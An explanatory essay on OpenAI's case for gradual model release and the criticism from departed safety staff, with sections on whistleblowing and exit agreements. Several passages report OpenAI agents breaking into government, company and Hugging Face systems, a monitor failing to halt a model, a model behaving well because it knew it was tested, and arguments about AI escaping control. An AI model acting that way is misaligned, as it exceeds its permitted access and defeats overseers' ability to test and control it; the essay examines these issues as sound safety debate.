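# OpenAI's case for releasing AI models gradually, and the criticism from safety staff who left

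## OpenAI's argument for gradual release

OpenAI is the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded it in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It now does business through a for-profit public benefit corporation that the nonprofit still controls. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. Its leaders have long defended pursuing this mission through what they call iterative deployment, in which the company releases successively stronger models, learns from their use, and improves its safeguards before the next release.

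Iterative deployment is a theory of change, an account of how an organisation expects its actions to bring about the result it wants. The actions here are mostly product launches, so if the theory is right, selling frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) itself contributes to safety. Safety staff who left OpenAI have disputed this. Some say the company did not take the care it promised, which a critic can believe while still accepting the theory. Others say the method itself fails as models grow stronger, even if OpenAI follows it faithfully. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether these criticisms are right, because much of the testing that would settle the matter happens inside the company.

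### The Charter

OpenAI's Charter, a short text from April 2018 and the company's best-known statement of principles, contains no argument for gradual release. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) found the Charter's wording unchanged since at least March 2019. In the Charter, OpenAI commits to research that would make AGI safe and to getting the rest of the field to adopt that research. The company also expects to publish less of its work as safety and security concerns grow, while sharing more on safety, policy and standards.

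OpenAI fears that a race in the late stages of AGI development would leave no time for safety precautions. It therefore promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but OpenAI's example of a typical trigger is that the other project is more likely than not to succeed within two years.

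The OpenAI Charter does not oblige OpenAI to release models in steps, or early, or at all. In the closest passage, OpenAI holds that it must stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy work and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. That is a reason to build powerful models, but not to release them to the public. OpenAI also writes that it expects to publish less, which suggests, if anything, less public release.

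Whether the Charter still governs OpenAI is less clear than press coverage suggested. Altman's *Our principles* (April 2026) set out five new principles and left out the Charter's promise to stand aside. Euronews, in *OpenAI just changed its principals* (2026), reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safety-minded rival. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, with the promise intact. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which set the terms on which the state would not oppose OpenAI's restructuring, commits the company to keep publishing the Charter and describes it as the principles the new corporation "will use to execute the Mission".

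But a duty to publish a text is weaker than a duty to follow it. Under the same agreement, the nonprofit must give the state 21 days' notice before it consents to a change in the corporation's mission, but the list of changes that need notice does not include the Charter. In its public policy agenda of June 2026, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as guiding its work. OpenAI has therefore published two sets of principles without specifying in either which would apply if a careful competitor pulled ahead.

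### The argument of 2023

OpenAI first made the case for gradual release at length in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, an essay it published in February 2023, about three months after launching ChatGPT. The essay defines AGI as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. This is looser than the definition in OpenAI's Charter, which describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

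OpenAI writes that most expert predictions about AI have been wrong so far, and that what seems right in theory often plays out strangely in practice. It argues that a laboratory that plans without real-world experience will therefore prepare for the wrong problems. If nobody can foresee how a system will go wrong, the way to find out is to put it to use and watch, in "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration".

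Learning this way means learning from failures, which OpenAI wants to happen early, with weaker systems, while the stakes are relatively low. A chatbot that invents a legal precedent embarrasses the lawyer who relied on it, but a comparable fault in a far stronger system might do irreversible damage.

OpenAI also argues that a gradual transition gives people, policymakers and institutions time to experience the technology, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. Even if OpenAI's engineers learned nothing new from a release, a legislature or a school system could still learn a good deal from it. OpenAI hopes that gradual release will reduce the number of "one shot to get it right" situations, in which the first serious test of a technology is also the last.

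OpenAI also argues that safety and capability have to advance together, because its best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. Its condition is that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress must increase, but it does not say how to measure that ratio.

This argument is persuasive against building AGI in secret and unveiling it all at once, but it has gaps as a case for any particular release schedule. Lessons from one model have to carry over to the next, and the interval between releases has to be long enough for people to learn and act. OpenAI weakens its own case on the second condition when it says, late in the essay, that even if the transition to AGI starts slowly, "we expect it to happen pretty quickly in the final stages", since AI may speed up its own development. People would then have the least time to learn and act when failures would do the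 most harm. OpenAI's remedy is for AGI developers to coordinate on slowing down at critical junctures, which no company can bring about through its own release schedule.

OpenAI also writes in the essay that if the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment shifted, for instance because releases empowered malicious actors or accelerated an unsafe race, "we would significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". It does not specify a threshold, a measurement or who would decide. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from advanced AI, read a draft at Altman's invitation and told him that the sentence was too vague to understand. The published version added the words "around continuous deployment", which specify what would change but not when.

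OpenAI has since filled part of the gap. Its Preparedness Framework, first issued in December 2023, is a written policy for testing models for severe risks and deciding what safeguards a release needs. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General also records that a safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release even where the company's risk thresholds would permit it. On safety and security matters, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of shareholders. The committee's members must still use their own judgement to decide when to halt a release.

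### Continuous progress and the dispute over GPT-2

In March 2025, OpenAI gave a new basis for the argument in *How we think about safety and alignment*. (Alignment is the work of making an AI system act in accordance with human intentions and values.) OpenAI used to picture AGI as a single moment when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

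What counts as careful depends on how AI is expected to progress. If a sudden jump is coming, today's models are useful mainly for practice, and a laboratory should treat them with more caution than their apparent power warrants. If progress comes in modest steps, the current model is the best evidence about the next one, and a company that withholds the model loses that evidence. "In the continuous world view, deployment aids rather than opposes safety," OpenAI writes. It says people who expected a jump saw the launch of ChatGPT as a setback for safety, while those who expected steps saw it as a chance to learn.

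However, danger can rise suddenly even when progress is continuous. Suppose a computer intrusion requires ten successive steps, and a model has the same, independent chance of completing each one. At 70 per cent per step, the model completes the intrusion less than 3 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent, it succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. A steady gain in skill has made a rare event likely, and experience with the weaker model would have given little warning. Steady progress in the laboratory may also look uneven to the public, which sees only the models that OpenAI chooses to release.

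OpenAI concedes some of this, saying that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive for future systems and training paradigms". It also accepts that a future model's risks may be unacceptable even relative to its benefits. In that case, OpenAI would probably test the model in secure settings, and might limit access to trusted users or release tools the AI had developed instead of the AI itself. This is a more practical version of the 2023 escape clause because it describes what OpenAI might do, though it leaves the conditions for doing so to the Preparedness Framework.

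The document's example of the old, discontinuous way of thinking is GPT-2, a text generator from 2019. A former insider objected to this example. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, with checks in between. In February 2019 it announced a version with 1.5 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts) but released only a small one with 124 million, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November.

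OpenAI watched for misuse between stages and reported no strong evidence of it. Outside researchers studied how credible the text seemed to readers and whether extremists could adapt the model for propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that by November caught about 95 per cent of the largest model's output.

Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and worked on GPT-2's release, left the company in 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he answered that the gradual release of GPT-2 already reflected iterative deployment, and that many safety experts had appreciated the caution given what people knew at the time. He is right about the history, because OpenAI published a weak version, studied the results and then published a stronger one, which is the procedure it now recommends.

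Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. In posts on X, he argued that under the new account, concerns would count as alarmist unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it the company would keep shipping. He considered that mentality very dangerous for advanced systems. In its defence, OpenAI can point to its statement in the same document that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. But a company applying that principle in February 2019 would have done roughly what OpenAI did with GPT-2. The model later proved harmless, but that is weak evidence that nine months of checking was a mistake. Altman has since moved closer to Brundage's view. He still calls the worry about GPT-2 misplaced, but he credits it with leading OpenAI to discover iterative deployment.

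### Two outside objections

The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, accepted that early chatbots were probably harmless but objected that they "burn timeline". He argued that each impressive release attracts money and competitors, which brings dangerous AI sooner and leaves alignment researchers fewer years to prepare. He cited forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus, where the expected date of superintelligence had moved from about 2043 to 2031, cutting the time available from twenty years to eight.

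He also pointed out that OpenAI was not following its own argument. A company that wanted society to adjust gradually would release one model, then wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing another. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot in February 2023, and planned to announce GPT-4 within months.

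The shift in forecasts is weaker evidence than the short gaps between launches. Alexander himself thought Metaculus had probably over-reacted, and the shift doesn't show how much of the acceleration OpenAI caused, since rivals might have made similar advances without it. The short gaps bear on whether OpenAI follows its theory, but they don't refute the theory itself.

Alexander had not asked OpenAI for its answer, so he wrote the best replies he could think of. One was that a responsible company with a two-year lead does better to use it to slow down at the end, when researchers can study dangerous systems, than early on, when they can study only mild ones. This works only if the company can keep its lead, and Alexander noted that Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's. Events since then have not strengthened the reply. Altman and Pachocki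 (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that the incentives around commercial and national competition "are hard to escape".

Another reply is that if researchers find the efficient algorithms early, further progress will depend on building ever larger computers, which is slow and conspicuous. If they hold back, a future AI might find those algorithms on its own and improve very quickly using existing hardware. This is a serious argument, but it assumes that people can find most of the easy gains before AI starts doing the research. Altman and Pachocki expect AI that does AI research to become the main factor in how fast the field progresses within a few years, which implies that plenty of gains remain for it to find.

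The reply that has held up best is the one Alexander called the fire alarm. A frightening but survivable incident might persuade companies and governments to act, and it would be better for this to happen five years before the most dangerous systems than five months before. In 2026 OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) broke into government systems and those of several companies, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese account of a New York Times report. By August OpenAI was slowing work on its most advanced models to strengthen protections, according to NPR's *OpenAI says it will slow its AI model development* (2026). The alarm did produce a response, but nobody yet knows whether it came early enough.

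Soares objects to the theory itself. In his comments on Altman's draft, he wrote that deploying weak systems does little to avert the one-shot situations he expects or to smooth out the sharp changes he foresees. He gave little argument for this there, but he and his institute have argued elsewhere, roughly, that a system too weak to escape human control has no opportunity to show what it would do if it could escape. The first system strong enough to escape would therefore be a new kind of test, and if it failed, nobody would be able to apply what was learned.

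He also argued that OpenAI could learn a great deal from its models without releasing them, by studying their inner workings. He thought that if progress in capabilities stopped at once, researchers would still have many years of alignment work to do on existing systems. The alignment researchers Alexander spoke to also said that existing models kept them fully occupied. One thought the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

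OpenAI's best answer is that laboratory study cannot replace real-world use. Fraudsters and lonely teenagers will do things with a chatbot that no tester thought of, and institutions cannot adapt to a product they have not encountered. This answer is strong for misuse and social disruption but weaker for misalignment, because researchers can study a model's inner workings as well before release as after it. To address misalignment, OpenAI hopes to use safety methods that improve as models do. For example, it reports using the reasoning abilities of its o1 model to improve that model's alignment. OpenAI says it is "not yet proven" that such methods will work on systems smarter than people.

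The disagreement is over how much a very strong system will differ from the last weak one. Experiments on weak systems can't settle this, though a growing number of surprises would support Soares's view. Altman now expects emergent behaviours to become harder to predict as the technology advances. This supports his earlier distrust of theory, but it also means that developers learn less from each model about the next.

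### What changed in 2026

In *Our principles*, Altman presents iterative deployment as part of a broader idea, resilience. He argues that society needs time to contend with, understand and integrate each successive level of AI capability. The 2023 essay was mostly about people and institutions adjusting, but Altman now wants active defences, such as countermeasures that work against any new pathogen, and the rapid use of AI to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. He adds that OpenAI must also make safe systems and do technical alignment work. He expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work".

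Six weeks later, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, described deploying systems and learning from their use as the company's second phase, without using the phrase "iterative deployment". They said the company was now entering a third phase, in which the main task was to make advanced AI abundant and useful to everyone. They also wanted an international organisation that could slow frontier development "when needed", so that safety and alignment could keep pace.

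In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI reports that during that summer's slowdown it began applying safeguards earlier in training and across more of its internal testing. Previously, it had concentrated on preparing models for public release. It also paused reinforcement learning, a training method that uses feedback to improve a model's behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller runs and other research continued.

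In September, Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. In a commentary with the same title, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) summarised him as saying that OpenAI would unilaterally hold back further scaling as needed. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would amount to a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that standard aspirational. OpenAI also scrapped the release of a new model over safety concerns, according to the Otago Daily Times (2026).

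By November, OpenAI was setting out its safeguards by stage. *Managing frontier AI risk* covers research, where the company contains models in isolated environments, then use inside the company, and then public release. The 2023 essay had mentioned that independent review before training might one day be important, but its main argument was about release, and a careful release schedule does nothing to control what a model does before it is released.

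Altman was still defending iterative deployment at the DealBook Summit on 18 November 2026, 凤凰网 reported. He described the break-ins as part of a learning process and said that contact with reality is the only known way to make the technology safe. OpenAI had begun to slow its development three months earlier, but it did not specify in any text it published that year what level of risk would make it slow down again.

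## What departing safety staff said about OpenAI's conduct

Gradual release makes AI safer only if OpenAI does the safety work between releases, so the former staff who did that work are important witnesses. Their accounts are not equally reliable on every point, because some described decisions that affected their own teams, while others repeated what colleagues had told them.

### Leike and the computing pledge

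Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment research, ran its Superalignment team with the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Both men left in May 2024. Leike explained his reasons in a thread on X, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024).

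In the same thread, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time. He wanted OpenAI to put far more effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including security and monitoring. Fast Company Middle East's *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring ‘safety culture’* reported that he called leaving one of the hardest things he had ever done, because people urgently needed to learn how to control such systems. *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) reported that his team had also been "struggling for compute", the processing power that AI research runs on.

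Leike criticized how OpenAI carried out its plan, but he did not ask it to stop releasing models. He told the remaining staff that they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed. His complaint also bears on one part of the theory behind the plan. The 2023 essay required safety to advance faster than capability but gave no measure of either. Computing power is only an input to safety research, but anyone with the records can measure it, and OpenAI had promised a specific amount.

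OpenAI pledged the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to be spent over four years. This was a fixed amount, so its share of the total would shrink as the company bought more chips. Kahn reported in Fortune later in May 2024 that the team never came close to receiving it, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team within days of the two resignations, after about ten months, and folded the work into its wider research, so it could no longer argue that most of the four years remained to meet the pledge.

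Altman replied on the day of Leike's thread that Leike was right, and that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, followed with a longer statement signed by both him and Altman. They wrote that the company had laid the foundations for deploying stronger systems safely, that the next stage would need a tight feedback loop and rigorous testing, and that they would accept later release dates if a model fell short of their safety bar. They were defending iterative deployment, which Leike had not attacked. Neither reply addressed the computing power. In August 2024 Altman restated the computing pledge as at least 20 per cent for safety efforts across the entire company, which is easier to meet because work on today's chatbot can count towards it.

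Leike is a strong witness on the shortage because it affected his own team, and Kahn's sources support him. His view of OpenAI's priorities is weaker evidence, since heads of research often think their own field deserves more. Sutskever, who led the same team, wrote on leaving that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial.

Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, drew the much stronger conclusion that OpenAI had really abandoned safety work. He argued that OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to do this research, so people who believed in the danger would leave only if the company had given it up. But Leike sacrificed less than Salib supposed, because he joined Anthropic, a rival laboratory, within weeks and continued the same kind of research there. His move suggests that he expected the work to go better elsewhere, which is a serious criticism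 of OpenAI but far from proof that it had abandoned safety work.

### Kokotajlo's count and the test in India

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher and quit in April 2024. He had "lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI" (quoted in Salib). He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that he believed the company was fairly close to building AGI and was not ready for what would follow.

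He also said that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the long-term safety of AGI remained by August 2024. He said of the departures, "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up." OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record on capable and safe systems and that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial, but it did not offer a different count.

The number is good evidence that OpenAI lost a great deal of experience in a few months, but weaker evidence of why people left. Kokotajlo said he could not speak for everyone who had gone. John Schulman, a co-founder on Goldman's list of departures who also went to Anthropic, gave a different account. He wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support and that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to alignment research. The count also leaves out staff who worked on the safety of current models, and Kokotajlo acknowledged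 that some members of the Superalignment team had moved to other groups where they could do similar work.

He was better placed to judge two other matters, one of which was publication. He described a "chilling effect" on research into the risks of AGI and said communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence over what researchers could publish. If he was right, OpenAI was moving away from its Charter, in which it promised to share more safety research even as it published less of its other work.

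The other was regulation. As Kokotajlo understood the plan in 2022, companies would test for long-term dangers and commit voluntarily to what they would do if a model crossed a dangerous threshold. Legislators would then use the results as a template. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most powerful models. Kokotajlo called this "in some sense" a betrayal of the plan. A company can oppose a particular bill and still favour regulation, but he and William Saunders, another former employee, told the bill's sponsor that OpenAI's objections did not seem to be in good faith.

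Kokotajlo's most concrete charge was that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that was supposed to review new models for major risks before the public used them. He told the New York Times in June 2024 that the test took place in India in late 2022, inside Microsoft's Bing search engine. He said the board learned of it from reports of Bing behaving strangely and then did nothing to stop a wider launch. Microsoft first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it confirmed that they had used an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

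Kokotajlo was repeating what colleagues had told him, so Microsoft's reversal is stronger evidence than his account. There is also some support from inside OpenAI. A 2025 Atlantic article, quoted in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. It reported that OpenAI's directors had discovered a breach of the safety board's protocols before they dismissed Altman in November 2023.

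The Indian test resembled what iterative deployment recommends, a limited trial before a general launch, but it lacked the check between stages that makes such a trial more than an early release. This was primarily Microsoft's failure to follow the method, and it is little evidence about whether the method works.

Steven Adler announced in January 2025 that he had left OpenAI after four years of working on safety there. He called the race to AGI a very risky gamble, Fortune (2025) reported. Writing about the whole industry, he said that no laboratory had solved alignment and that even one that wanted to be responsible would face rivals willing to cut corners. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reported Altman's later position that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. Adler would presumably agree that it must,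 but he doubted that one company's good intentions were enough.

### Robinson's case against trial and error

Leike and Kokotajlo had mostly accused OpenAI of neglecting its plan, but David Robinson attacked the plan by name. On 3 October 2026, after three and a half years at the company, he published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" in The Atlantic. He had helped draft the current Preparedness Framework and had overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) described his job as leading transparency work on the safety team.

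Robinson led the people who turned the technical teams' knowledge into documents that outsiders could follow, as the commentator Josh Marshall explained in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*. He could therefore see how launches ran, how much time the safety work got and what the company was prepared to put in writing. He is not a programmer or a data scientist, so he is a less direct witness on whether researchers can align a much stronger model.

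Robinson mainly argues that what OpenAI calls iterative deployment is "trial and error", in which the company finds out what is going wrong and then strengthens its safeguards. He grants that OpenAI has benefited from this approach. But in a passage reproduced in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he writes that it "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow in scale as systems become more capable. This objection to the method would hold even if every employee did their job well, and Robinson calls his former colleagues smart and hard-working.

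He also writes that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" and does not reach the level of care it needs. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* describes the evidence in his essay. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer, OpenAI tightened its security, but its defences then failed again. An automatic monitor raised the alarm but did not shut the model down, and it took two and a half hours for a person to stop the training run.

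Robinson's alternative is to run AI laboratories like nuclear power stations or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning (Сизов, 2026, *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»*). He argues that one person's mistake should never be enough to cause a disaster. As far as he knows, he never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or reactors from melting down. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he writes (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*).

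The comparison has limits. Aviation also advanced by trial and error, and learned much of what it knows from crashes. Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor who does research at OpenAI, made a related point in response to the essay, saying that AI has advanced as far in a few years as aviation did between the Wright brothers and an industry that carries billions of people. Aviation had time to absorb the lessons of its crashes, and AI does not have that time. This explains why OpenAI lacks an airline's habits, but it is not much of a reason to keep the present pace.

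Backup systems protect against faults that occur separately, such as a stuck valve and a tired operator, but a model that recognises when someone is testing it might get past several safeguards for that one reason. Robinson accepts that existing tests can't show whether a model that scores well will also behave well in use. According to 新智元, Apollo Research, an outside testing group, similarly concluded that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was aware of being tested so often that its good behaviour did not prove whether it was aligned.

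Robinson therefore wants researchers to develop a new science, in addition to borrowed engineering, that could establish that a model will behave safely when unmonitored. He wants this done before anyone builds markedly stronger systems. This demand goes further than the airport comparison suggests, because nobody knows how long the science would take to develop, and waiting for it could mean a long halt.

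OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. A spokesperson added that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. OpenAI's decision that week to scrap the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed the company's own safety tests, is evidence that it does hold models back. But the summer's slowdown came only after the break-ins, and Robinson objects to that order of events.

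Robinson repeated his charge in two interviews that month. He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the "culture is broken". He told Ezra Klein of the New York Times that the government should regulate AI as it does nuclear power and aviation. The essay had asked readers to look beyond specific rules and laws to the companies' culture. These positions are consistent because Robinson thinks the pressure for safety has to come from outside the companies.

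### The argument in numbers

To test Robinson's argument with invented figures, suppose that each release carries a 10 per cent chance of a serious failure, independent of the others. The chance that ten releases all go well is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent, so the chance of at least one failure is about 65 per cent. After thirty releases it is about 96 per cent. "Guarantees" is therefore slightly exaggerated, but less so the more models a company releases.

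OpenAI could accept all of this, because it argued in 2023 that people learn through early failures. Robinson's second claim, that failures grow, is harder for OpenAI to answer. Suppose a failure in the first release does 1 unit of harm, and that harm doubles with each later release. Expected harm is the chance of a failure multiplied by the harm it would do.

| Release | Harm if it fails | Expected harm at a constant 10% risk | Risk that keeps expected harm at 0.1 |
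|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 5% |
| 5 | 16 | 1.6 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 512 | 51.2 | 0.02% |

If the risk stays constant, the ten releases together carry an expected harm of about 102 units, half of it from the last one. Just to keep expected harm from rising with each release, OpenAI would have to halve the risk every time, reaching about one chance in 5,000 by the tenth. Even then, the chance of at least one failure across the ten releases would be about 19 per cent.

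The calculation leaves out learning between releases, which is the main benefit OpenAI claims for gradual release. If each release teaches the company something, the risk should fall, but it has to fall fast enough to offset the growth in potential harm. Even if the risk dropped by a fifth each time, expected harm would still rise by 60 per cent per release. Nobody has measured how fast the risk falls or the potential harm grows for actual models.

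A company would also have trouble knowing that it had reached one in 5,000. Ten releases can reveal a risk of roughly one in ten, but no developer will ever release enough models to observe a risk of one in 5,000. The evidence would have to come from analysis and testing beforehand, as it does for a reactor. I think this is the best reason to take Robinson's nuclear comparison seriously.

The downsides of not releasing a model are missing too. Users would lose the benefits, institutions would have less time to adapt, and a less careful rival might release a similar model anyway. An unreleased model can still cause harm. Robinson's main examples of failure happened during testing and training, so counting releases understates the number of chances for something to go wrong. If a failure were irreversible, there would be no later release in which to apply the lesson. Robinson cites a warning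 about that danger from Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined the board of its nonprofit foundation in September 2026.

### How far the testimony goes

Safety staff who are content seldom publish essays about why they stay, so the public hears mostly from the unhappy ones. But staying at a company also shapes employees' opinions. Kokotajlo warned that what counts as a reasonable view inside a company depends on majority opinion and incentives. Marshall suspected that even Robinson had absorbed some of OpenAI's assumptions in three years there.

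Because of confidentiality, departing staff can usually describe the mood and priorities at OpenAI but not unpublished test results, so their testimony is vaguest where detail would help most. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over their handling of sensitive information just before Robinson's essay appeared.

Both OpenAI and its critics have financial or competitive interests that complicate the dispute. Some readers of Robinson's essay wanted everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). That is a fair request, though former employees who still own shares lose money if their criticism hurts the company, and Kokotajlo had been willing to forfeit his. Leike joined a competitor whose business relies partly on its reputation for safety. Robinson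 hired a public relations firm, Spitfire Strategies, to handle the attention. OpenAI's spokespeople represent a company with far more at stake than any of its critics.

Colleagues also disagree about the same events. Brundage responded to the essay by saying that iterative deployment may have made sense in the days of GPT-3 but no longer did. The pseudonymous poster roon, who has worked at OpenAI, told him that it had been a huge success. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, who left in July 2026 after almost nine years, sided with Robinson, whom he described as sober and free of ideology. Achiam said that safety practices that had worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious accidents. Roon and Achiam may both be right, since a method can succeed with one generation of models and fail with the next.

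## The "Right to Warn" letter and whether staff can speak

OpenAI says gradual release gives society time to adapt, but people can adapt only to what they know about. Users can see how a new model answers questions, but not which safety tests it failed, what the company knew when it launched the model, or what a stronger one is already doing inside the company. If OpenAI doesn't publish this information, the public will mostly learn it from employees, provided they are free to talk.

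### The letter of June 2024

Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies asked for that freedom in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter dated 4 June 2024. Eleven were from OpenAI, including four current employees, and two were from Google DeepMind, including one current employee. The four current OpenAI employees and two former ones signed anonymously. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, endorsed the letter, as did Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook.

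The signers said that AI companies know a great deal that the public does not about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. The companies had only weak duties to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. They also had strong financial reasons to avoid oversight, so the signers did not trust all of them to share it voluntarily. That left employees to inform the public, but their confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise concerns only with the company itself. Whistleblower law was little help because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks the signers feared came from legal activity.

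They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with financial benefits a person has already earned.
- It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns about risks with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
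- It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also take such concerns to the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The signers qualified the last request by accepting that nobody should release confidential information unnecessarily and that, once an adequate anonymous channel existed, staff should try it before going public. Until then, they wanted staff to remain free to go public. They did not specify who would decide whether a channel was adequate or had failed, and a company and a worried employee would probably disagree about both.

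The signers questioned a premise of OpenAI's case for gradual release, that releasing models lets society find out what it needs to know. If the signers were right, the public sees the product while the company keeps much of the evidence about its risks, and legislators who respond to the product may prepare for the wrong dangers. This is not an argument against gradual release, because a company could fix the problem without changing its release schedule. OpenAI's argument would be stronger if the company granted all four requests.

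### The exit agreements

OpenAI's staff had a particular reason to ask for the first commitment. Until May 2024, the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake they had already earned. The agreement also barred them from mentioning that it existed.

Kokotajlo refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Vox reported the terms in May 2024 and followed up with leaked documents. Altman said he was embarrassed, had not known about the clause, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then found his signature on company documents that authorised OpenAI to take it back. Within days, OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers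 and promised not to cancel vested equity. It also released former staff from their non-disparagement agreements, unless the company had also agreed not to disparage them.

Altman's point that OpenAI never used the clause is a limited defence, since the company had no reason to use it against employees who signed and kept quiet. The clause also makes the silence of people who left before May 2024 poor evidence that they were content.

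In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up any whistleblower payments the regulator might award. These allegations went further than the equity affair, because promises not to criticise a former employer in public are common in business, but federal rules forbid companies to obstruct reports to the regulator. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to make such reports.

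### The case for confidentiality

In reply to the letter, OpenAI told reporters that staff already had an anonymous hotline, and it cited its new Safety and Security Committee. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI had announced the committee only a week before the letter and had put many of its own board members on it. Neither measure addressed the signers' complaint that staff could raise concerns only with the company.

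There are also good reasons for secrecy. A laboratory's training methods are valuable to competitors, who could use them to build the same model with fewer safeguards. Espionage is a current concern at OpenAI. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that police had arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. Confidentiality can also help safety work, because a researcher may write more bluntly about a model's faults if the memo is unlikely to reach the press.

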